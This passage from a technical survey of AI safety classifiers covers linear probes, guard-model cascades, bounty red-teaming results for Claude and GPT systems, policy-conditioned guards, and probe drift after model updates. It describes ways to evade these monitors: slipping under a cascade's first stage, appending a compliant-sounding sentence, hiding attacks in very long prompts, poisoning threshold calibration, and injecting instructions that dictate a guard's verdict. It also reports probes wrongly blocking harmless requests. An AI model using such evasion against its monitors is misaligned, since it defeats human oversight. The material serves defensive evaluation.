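The weighted error combines all the test sets, so it doesn't show whether the cascade fixes the probe's trouble with narratives. Flash receives a harmful story only if the probe's score is uncertain, so it can't catch one that the probe scores very low.

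### The system Anthropic put into production

Anthropic's production system uses the first idea, mixing the scores. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues give the final score as

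final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × guard logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the guard's is −3, the final score is −0.25. With a final threshold of 0, the guard's low score would correct a false alarm from the probe. If the probe's logit is 4 instead, the final score is 0.85, and the system blocks the exchange despite the guard's low score.

The system refused roughly one query for every 110 exchanges that the probe passed on.

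In an earlier test on stored attacks, a similar cascade let fewer attacks through than the Haiku guard alone and used a hundredth of the compute. At that level of compute, it can have sent at most about 1% of exchanges to the guard, compared with 5.5% in production. The production system may use a more cautious threshold, or real traffic may score higher on the probe than the test conversations did.

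### Can an attacker just satisfy the probe?

A cascade's guard can't catch anything that the first stage clears. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage if attacks on it are easier to find. A cascade could score well on a fixed set of attacks and still have this problem, because nobody wrote those attacks to fool the first stage. Combining the probe's and guard's scores doesn't help either, because the system combines them only after the probe has sent the exchange to the guard.

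The main reply is that the first stage can flag far more traffic than a detector that works alone. Flagging 5.5% of traffic would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal, but here it usually means only a second check. To avoid that check, an attack has to score below the highest-scoring 5.5% of ordinary traffic and stay below that threshold while the model writes the harmful answer, because the probe keeps scoring until the answer ends.

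Users of a closed service also see only whether the system blocked them, not the probe's score. When an attack fails, they can't easily tell which stage gave the higher score. This slows the search for attacks but doesn't prevent it. Researchers have published attacks that defeated both probes and guard models. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues said that operators would need to red-team these detectors before relying on them.

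### Four systems under human attack

Anthropic has since paid people to attack four of its systems, including the production cascade. The method comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose first bounty programme invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000. In the later campaigns, red-teamers tried to find a single jailbreak strategy that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

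Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. Each answer is graded against a list of expected details and must score at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. The table includes a 95% interval for each rate, calculated on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

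| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two guards | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

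The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of the four, but the interval for its rate contains the rates of the other three. If the two cascades were equally easy to break, at most one of their six combined vulnerabilities would be in the cascade with the probe about half the time, because it received fewer queries. One more vulnerability would have doubled its rate and put it above both the exchange classifier and the cascade of two guards.

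The evidence is better that checking the prompt and answer together helps. The three later systems all do this, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate guards. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the later three would have 8 or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities by chance only about 4% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest, because red-teamers refine one idea over many queries and may share ideas.

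The time attackers needed is even harder to compare. The one vulnerability in the cascade with a probe took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The average discovery time for the cascade of two guards was 33 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues also looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on all eight questions. Red-teamers found four against the separate guards and, after 100 hours, one against the exchange classifier. They found none against either cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two guards, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty campaign that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

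### What else changed between campaigns

The four systems protected three different models, and the results also depend on each model's own refusals and how detailed its answers are. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little when comparing the first two systems, because a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers.

Anthropic also changed the bounty's terms before testing the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers practice questions with the marking criteria. These changes should have made attackers more effective. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so people had less reason to submit a strategy that got answers to six or seven, even though it would still count as a high-risk vulnerability.

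The two cascades were red-teamed under the same terms, and both used a guard fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 as the second stage, so they are the fairest comparison in the set. But they protected different models, and one used a probe in place of the smaller guard and also included the probe's output in the final score. To measure the probe's contribution, Anthropic would have to give similar groups of red-teamers the same model protected by the probe alone, the guard alone, and both together.

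### Which frontier models use both?

Anthropic uses the same two-stage design for a newer model, Claude Fable 5, according to its June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cybersecurity use and passes suspicious exchanges to a trained language model. The decision to block combines both verdicts. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Claude Opus 5 has the same kind of system.

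OpenAI added activation classifiers to two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra. It says the classifiers focus on sensitive domains and can intervene. According to NeuralTrust, they monitor the model as it generates an answer, and a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. The vendor also describes a text-based cascade, in which a fast classifier looks for biological or cybersecurity topics and a trained reasoning model then makes a judgment.

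OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards for its next model, Astra, build on those for GPT-5.6, and also credits the model's own training. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so Astra's detectors might contribute little to a low attack success rate.

The evidence from Google is less specific. Google uses probes in Gemini to screen for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues tested their cascade in experiments, and it is unclear whether the production system has a similar second stage.

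Anthropic and OpenAI have also made false alarms less disruptive for users. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead on most interfaces. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI says Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they inconvenience harmless users. That figure covers all the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the activation classifiers add.

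A wide safety margin can remain a problem after launch. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline requests as a precaution.

### Outside tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic asked several groups to attack Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and around its release. Most attempts were in a public bounty, which used Opus 4.8 with the same guard and a probe trained on the same data. About 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked on a single task and no universal jailbreak. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

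Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked. A determined attacker might be able to do both.

Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent, which could backtrack, had up to 400 turns to get the protected model to complete short cyber tasks, if necessary by splitting them into smaller steps. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5 and on 57% with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. But Anthropic had trained Fable 5's classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. If those attacks resembled the agent's, the 5% partly reflects performance on familiar techniques.

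In two tests of the final launch version of Fable 5, the results depended heavily on the choice of attack. One outside partner sent the model harmful single-message requests, both plainly worded and using 30 public jailbreaks, and it complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was free to develop its own attack. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-message questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

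After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole task. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It cautions that these times don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

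## Which adapts better to a new category of harm?

A developer can fit a probe to a new category of harm with few labelled examples, and a guard that reads a written rule needs none. However, an August 2026 audit found that probes and fast guards mostly detect whether a text sounds like a violation, regardless of which rule applies. A model that wrote out its reasoning did much better, but doing so makes each check far slower.

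### Three ways to add a category

Suppose a tutoring site decides to block betting tips but still wants to help with homework about odds. A guard model with fixed categories probably has no category for this rule.

The site could fit a new probe on pairs of texts, one that breaks the rule and one that follows it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured how many pairs this takes. They built a difference-of-means probe on a small Llama model to detect breaches of written rules in 20 areas, such as data protection and finance. Its average AUROC was 0.888 with two pairs per area, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty. With all the training pairs, about 30 to 200 per area, it reached only 0.952. The choice of pairs mattered little. But the probe also needed other labelled pairs to choose a layer and set a threshold, so the site would need somewhat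 more than ten.

Fitting a new probe takes seconds if the activations are already saved. But each new probe adds its own false alarms, so ten probes that each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic could together flag up to 1%.

To make a constitutional classifier block a new category such as betting tips, the developer adds it to the forbidden topics, adds probability homework to the permitted ones, generates new examples and retrains the guard. The developer doesn't need real examples, but does need many synthetic ones. Anthropic's 2025 study used about 70,000 prompts for biological weapons alone. The developer also has to check that the retrained guard still works on the old categories.

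A policy-conditioned guard takes the rule as part of its input, so the site only has to write it down.

| Method | Labelled examples of the new category | Training | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 10 to 20 pairs, plus more to set the layer and threshold | Seconds, with saved activations | One weighted sum |
| Retrained guard | Often tens of thousands, which can be synthetic | Fine-tuning a language model | One run of the guard |
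| Policy-conditioned guard | None | None | Reading the rule and the text, sometimes with written reasoning |

### Guards that read a rule

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models fine-tuned to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains one way to run them, in which the operator puts the policy in the system message. The model then reasons in writing and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

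OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the same models before fine-tuning. These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that labelled each of seven unrelated policies correctly 90% of the time would score 48%. The improvement suggests that fine-tuning helped the models apply policies, but OpenAI didn't test whether their labels change when the same text comes with a different policy.

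OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be slow and expensive to run. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who have too few examples to train a classifier and can tolerate a delay. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own similar model examines, and sometimes runs that model in the background so that users don't have to wait. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI says it has used up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in recent launches.

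*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tried to shorten the reasoning. Its model, Latent Policy Guard, has 4 billion parameters and receives a numbered list of rules along with the text. The model takes the vector from its last layer, transforms it and uses it as the next input, instead of writing its reasoning in words. It does this ten times, four for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules, and then writes a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

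The training set had about 40,000 records, with reasoning written by a larger model. Li and colleagues varied the list of rules from record to record so that LPG couldn't memorise them. LPG took 0.75 seconds per check on average. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning took 8.4 seconds, and a 4-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard, a policy-conditioned guard that gives its verdict directly, took 0.23 seconds.

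An operator with many policies may not want the guard to process all of them every time. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that starts with only a short description of what each policy covers. The guard selects the relevant policies, retrieves their full text and then judges what the agent did.

### Rules built from activations

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to activations instead of text. It uses a small neural network trained to detect 23 "cognitive elements" in the protected model's activations, such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling someone to click a link. Each element needs about 300 short training examples, which GPT-4.1 wrote.

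An operator then combines the elements in a logical formula. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority is

threatening AND taxation

The rule fires if both elements appear in the same conversation, even at different points. The tutoring site's rule might combine "recommending" with "gambling". If the network already detects both elements, adding the rule takes no training. Otherwise the site has to produce examples of the missing element and retrain the network, but not the protected model.

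GAVEL averaged an AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse of Mistral-7B, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on activations from each kind and 0.87 for Llama Guard 4. GAVEL flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on related subjects, while the activation classifier flagged 7% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 3%.

These results probably overstate GAVEL's performance. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, and Rozenfeld and colleagues used 50 misuse conversations from each category to set the thresholds. GAVEL also flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, which is far too many for a detector that blocks conversations on its own.

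Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, after telling GPT-4 what to look for in each category. The two did about equally well on undisguised misuse. When harmless chatter surrounded the harmful content, GPT-4 caught only 12% of conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those with election propaganda, while GAVEL caught over 85% in every category. This favours activations, but none of these attacks were designed to avoid the elements that GAVEL detects.

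GAVEL is designed so that changing a rule's formula changes what triggers it. But the formula can use only conditions that have a corresponding element. For example, a rule that personal data must be deleted within 90 days would need a way to compare numbers.

### What happens when the rule changes?

A policy-conditioned guard might flag a request for a betting tip because of the site's rule, or because the request resembles something the guard learned to flag in training. A researcher can tell which by changing the rule and keeping the request the same.

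Li and colleagues took texts that violated a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B then labelled the texts safe 64% of the time, or 82% with written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard did so 36% of the time, even though it, unlike Qwen3-4B, was fine-tuned for custom rules. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers changed only the order of the rules. They designed LPG to avoid these failures.

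Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test on LPG itself, using 182 violations it had flagged. Deleting the violated rule changed the verdict to safe in 44.5% of cases. Replacing it with a rule that permitted the same behaviour changed only 7.1% of the verdicts. Yet in related tests, LPG cited the correct rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time.

LPG can therefore find the relevant rule without applying it. If a company kept personal data for 400 days, LPG might cite the data retention rule and flag the case whether the limit was 90 days or 500. This would also explain why deleting a rule changed more verdicts than replacing it, since LPG still has a relevant rule to cite after a replacement.

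Sadhu and colleagues call this failure "rule blindness" and report it for every probe and guard they tested. Their largest test of their own probe used OmniCompliance, a dataset that pairs a written rule with a scenario. They refitted the probe after each change:

| Text given to the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Shuffled rule and scenario | 0.955 |
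| Rule from another area and scenario | 0.955 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

None of the 20 areas showed a significant drop when the rule was missing or wrong. Deleting the rule also made almost no difference on four larger models, although two Qwen models showed small but significant drops in two areas each.

This test shows that the probe doesn't need the rule, but it can't show that a probe is unable to use one. A text classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.931 from the scenarios alone, so even a detector that could apply rules would gain little from applying them. Most of the guards in the audit also have fixed categories and don't take a rule as input, so their failure is unsurprising.

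LPG scored much higher without rules than with them, so it is too strong to say that changing the rule leaves its detection unchanged. On DynaBench, a set of conversations with long lists of rules, its AUROC was 0.913 with no rules, 0.681 with the correct rules and 0.687 with rules from an unrelated case, so having the right rules didn't help. Sadhu and colleagues think the rules pushed useful parts of the conversation out of LPG's limited input.

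### Two rules and two scenarios

A better test needs cases in which the scenario alone doesn't determine the answer. In their first attempt at such a test, Sadhu and colleagues paired each scenario with one rule that allowed it and another that forbade it. Their original probe scored no better than chance on these pairs. Probes trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of up to 0.943, but they could have done so just by learning which rules sound strict.

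The crossed design removes both shortcuts by combining two rules with two scenarios. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below a certain balance. The limit depends on whether the account is retail or institutional, and the second rule swaps the two limits:

| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Allowed |
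| Limits of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional | Allowed | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears in one case that is a violation and one that isn't. To get all four cases right, a detector has to identify the type of account, find its limit in the rule and compare that limit with $2,500. A detector that ignores the rule gives each scenario the same verdict under both rules, so it gets exactly two of the four cases right.

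Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 such sets, covering eight areas of regulation. Random guessing would get all four cases right in 6.25% of them.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0% |
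| Llama-3.1-8B, answering with one token | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning in writing | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Written reasoning made a very large difference, but Sadhu and colleagues tested it with one prompt on only 40 of the sets, so the 95% interval is wide (59% to 85%). They conclude that the task is solvable, but they don't claim that reasoning is necessary or always enough.

The failure may be due as much to the protected model as to the probe. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately. It probably hadn't made the comparison by then, so its activations would have held no answer for a probe to extract. A larger model might make the comparison without writing it out, but the audit used no model above 8 billion parameters for this test.

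### Evidence that guards can follow new rules

The audit didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons in writing, the only approach that worked on the crossed cases. Qwen3-4B also responded more reliably to a deleted rule when it reasoned in writing. Together with the improvement OpenAI measured from fine-tuning, these results are decent evidence that a reasoning guard can, at least sometimes, apply a rule it wasn't trained on.

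A guard model can write out its reasoning and still adapt poorly to new rules. GuardReasoner-8B writes out its reasoning, but Li and colleagues class it among the guards trained on fixed categories. On a test with custom rules, it labelled 63.2% of texts correctly, while the smaller Qwen3-4B labelled 77.3% correctly with reasoning and 75.6% without.

Some faster guards also do fairly well on unfamiliar rules. PolicyGuardBench tests whether web agents break a given policy. LPG had an F1 of 77.9 and the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard had 77.0, although neither was trained on the benchmark. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.5 and GPT-4o scored 87.8.

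However, a benchmark score can't prove that a guard applies the rules. Sadhu and colleagues found that simple word patterns predicted most of the labels in four of seven public compliance benchmarks. PolicyGuardBench wasn't among the seven, so it may or may not have the same problem.

### How far does a quickly fitted probe reach?

The probe's AUROC of 0.952 within an area is less impressive when compared with simple baselines. A probe with random weights scored 0.714 when the researchers used labelled data to choose its best layer. A probe trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones averaged 0.914, perhaps because violations tend to be described in negative language. Before the experiment, Sadhu and colleagues set a target of beating every simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but their probe did so in 11.

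They then tested it on unfamiliar data, using 11 datasets on regulatory compliance, professional advice and general safety. Each time, they trained it on ten of the datasets and tested it on the eleventh. With the full training data, the average AUROC was 0.728, exactly the same as for the word-counting classifier. With ten pairs from each training dataset, AUROC was 0.707. With ten pairs in total, it fell to 0.556, about as low as for random weights.

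Despite the tie, the results differed widely between datasets. When the regulatory cases from OmniCompliance were left out, the probe scored 0.783 and the word counter 0.523. On legal advice, the word counter scored higher, 0.865 to 0.549.

Probes did even worse when trained on one broad kind of data and tested on the other. Those trained only on compliance and professional advice had an average AUROC of 0.552 on safety data, and those trained only on safety data averaged 0.476 on compliance and professional advice. The second average combines 0.784 on OmniCompliance with scores of about 0.3 on financial and legal advice, where the probe tended to rank harmless texts above harmful ones. So a developer can't assume that a probe trained to detect dangerous requests will also catch breaches of company policy.

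Thresholds carry over poorly even between areas of regulation. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless cases in one area typically flagged 7% in another, but for one in every twenty combinations it flagged at least 26%.

Resetting the threshold can also improve an existing guard with little labelled data. At its default threshold, Qwen3Guard flagged few regulatory violations and had an F1 of 0.16. A new threshold chosen from ten labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.77. The probe scored 0.87 with a threshold chosen from the same pairs, but it had also been trained on cases from the same area.

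### What does this mean for jailbreaks?

The audit's main tests concern regulations, where a violation can depend on whether a balance is above or below a limit. Few jailbreaks depend on a threshold like that. A request for help making a chemical weapon, for example, is harmful under almost any policy, so a detector can catch it without being given a rule.

Ignoring the operator's rule matters more when one service allows a request that another forbids. A betting tip, for example, is harmless almost everywhere except on the tutoring site. In such cases, a guard that ignores the rule will either miss the new category or block requests the operator wants to allow. The probes that flagged most of the legitimate requests in Schwarz's matched pairs had a similar weakness.

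Sadhu and colleagues tested their probe on two public collections of jailbreak-related prompts. When trained on seven other safety datasets, it had an AUROC of 0.649 on JailbreakBench, below all five guards in the comparison, and 0.767 on WildJailbreak, below four of the five. Qwen3Guard scored 0.942 and 0.945. These results show that quick fitting is no substitute for the kind of training that went into Anthropic's probe. They don't show that probes are worse than guard models in general, because this probe was of the simplest kind and read activations from a 1-billion-parameter model. Qwen3Guard may also have seen similar prompts in training.

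The simple probe was also easy to fool. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a text made it miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught before, while the word counter missed only 3.4%. A sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. The probe reads only the last token, so the final words have too much influence. Averaging the activations over all tokens would use more of the text, but in this audit it reduced AUROC from 0.952 to 0.853.

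A reasoning guard has a different weakness, because the text it judges can contain instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to make the model write "access granted" against the instructions in its system message. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51.2% of these attempts, compared with 63.9% before fine-tuning. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which isn't their intended use. But when they work as guards, the policy is in the system message and the attacker's text comes after it, so an attacker could try to dictate the verdict in the same way.

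The methods can also be combined. A reasoning guard could enforce a new rule from the first day, and the developer could train a probe on its verdicts. The probe might learn only to recognize text that sounds like a violation, but that could be enough for the first stage of a cascade, where the reasoning guard would then apply the rule to whatever the probe flags.

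## Does a probe still work after the model or its setting changes?

A probe usually still works after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. After fine-tuning, it often still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but at its old threshold it may flag many more harmless prompts or miss attacks it used to catch. A different model generally needs a new probe. A guard model can run unchanged on any model's text, though the new model may write different answers and understand requests disguised in different ways.

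### Why a probe belongs to one model

Suppose a probe's weights are (1, 0.5, −1) and a harmful prompt gives h = (3, 0, −1), for a score of 4. Another model might store the same information in a different order, as (−1, 3, 0), and the same weights would then give 0.5. Nothing in training makes separate models use the same order, and they usually spread information across many numbers in different ways. Moving a probe to another layer of the same model causes a similar problem.

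In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) swapped probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length. The swapped probes did no better than chance.

A guard gives the same score to the same text whichever model it protects, but the harm its mistakes can cause depends on that model. Llama Guard's failure to catch requests in Base64 does little harm if it protects Llama-3.1-8B, which couldn't read Base64 either. The same failure becomes dangerous if the operator switches to one of the larger Qwen models that can read Base64.

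The new model's answers also affect how useful the guard's flags are. Three newer models that Bakker and Louizos tested gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of BeaverTails prompts. If a safer model cut the number of harmful exchanges from 100 to 20 in a million, and the guard's detection rate stayed at 95% and its false alarm rate at 0.1%, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from about 9% to about 2%.

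### Does the probe still rank prompts correctly?

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open chat models, then tested the same probes after updating the models, either by quantizing them or fine-tuning them with LoRA adapters. The tests covered six layers and four kinds of probe, trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse.

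| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families of methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% |

Among the harmful-request probes, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of the quantization and fine-tuning tests combined. Their median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for requests a model should refuse were the most stable.

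The updated models' activations usually still contained the information needed for detection. When Duan trained new probes on those activations, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had moved the activations away from the directions that the old probes measured.

Larger changes to a model don't always harm a probe more. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned for chat, and applied each probe unchanged to two descendants of its base model. One descendant was a chat version, and the other was a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, which the probes hadn't trained on.

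This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If the two groups formed round clouds of equal size, rotating that direction by an angle θ away from the probe's weights would leave cos θ of the separation between their scores. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models did better than this calculation predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's weighted sum.

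It isn't clear why Duan found so much more damage. Duan's probes read the last token at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and chose the layer that did best on training data. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) also found little change in AUROC at the best layer, but falls of up to 0.106 at other layers. They say their results can't explain why Duan's differ.

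These studies are indirect evidence about jailbreaks. They test detection of harmful requests or unsafe answers in general, and none reports how updating the model affects detection of an unseen attack family.

### Does the old threshold still work?

A model update can leave a probe's AUROC unchanged but alter the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose the probe's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every prompt's score, AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but the same threshold now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

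Shire and Kim measured how often this happens with real models. They set a linear probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold while replacing the model with a later release or a later stage of its training. Three of their 18 comparisons show the range of results:

| Update | AUROC before and after | False alarm rate after, relative to before | Detection rate before and after |
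|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base model to chat version | 0.917, 0.911 | About 17 times | 39.6%, 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B chat version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | About one-twentieth | 73.8%, 36.5% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 0.978, 0.977 | 1.2 times | 73.2%, 74.1% |

In the first row, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A developer who checked only AUROC would have seen almost no sign of this increase or of the lost detections in the second row.

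The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons that started from a base model and used prompts without a chat format. Eight of the other comparisons started from a model already trained for chat, as a company updating a chatbot is more likely to do. In six of those eight, the false alarm rate stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. But the two groups also used different prompt formats, so the starting model may not explain the difference.

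The purpose of the fine-tuning may matter too, as safety training seems to make a probe block more harmless requests than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the worst layer, the probe's false alarm rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. They think safety training may move harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. They ran each kind of training only once.

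Resetting the probe's threshold can be enough to correct its false alarm rate. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and used the probe's scores to set a new threshold. In the nine comparisons that started from a base model, this brought the average false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. A new threshold doesn't restore a probe's lost ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, though. After the first update in the table, the detection rate at the corrected threshold was 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.

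The stored prompts must be harmless and resemble the traffic the probe will screen. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores. If an attacker replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score above all the rest, the new threshold will be higher than every harmless prompt's score. When Shire and Kim simulated this, the probes caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

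A developer also needs to test the probe on harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the Phi-3 update, the probe's false alarm rate on ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%, but it flagged XSTest's harmless prompts more than twice as often as before. Tsatsos found a similar problem on OR-Bench, where probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

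### Can a learned mapping move the probe?

When fine-tuning has changed the ranking, a developer can try to map the new activations back to the old model's coordinates. Duan gave both versions of a model the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a matrix A that maps each new activation h to the old one. The old probe then computes w · (Ah) + b. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. For harmful requests, AUROC returned to about 0.95.

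The developer still has to check the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of mapping across 27 updates. The false alarm rate was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear mapping, and in 13 with a mapping restricted to rotations and reflections.

Unrelated models may have vectors of different lengths, so Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one vector and calculate its angle from the corresponding vector for each anchor:

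angle = arccos[(u · v) / (|u| |v|)]

Here u is the text's vector, v is the anchor's, and |u| is the length of u. If a request's vector is at angles of 40° and 80° to two anchors' vectors in one model, the angles might be 45° and 85° in another, even though the two models' activations are very different. The probe has one weight per anchor, so it can run on either model. Moving it requires running the anchors through the new model, but no new labels.

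In the safety test, Llama Guard 3 labelled each model's answers to BeaverTails and ToxicChat prompts, and the probes learned to predict those labels. The anchored probes had an average AUROC of 0.949 on BeaverTails and 0.875 on ToxicChat when tested on the model they were trained on. They scored 0.864 and 0.836 when applied to another model from the same group of six.

Anchored probes did less well on most models from other families. On three of these, AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.792 on BeaverTails and from 0.669 to 0.876 on ToxicChat. The BeaverTails figures are uncertain because there were few unsafe answers, only two to ten per model if they were as rare in the 200 test prompts as overall. The losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a 10% false alarm rate. An anchored probe could be a useful starting point for a new model, but these results don't justify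 using one without testing it on that model.

### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same but users start sending longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested this by putting requests for cyberattacks at the start or end of a large body of code, or just before its last part. They built harmless prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All but one of the probes below had been trained only on short prompts.

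| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using highest single tokens, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% |
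| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe averages the scores of all tokens equally, so the code around an attack works as padding.

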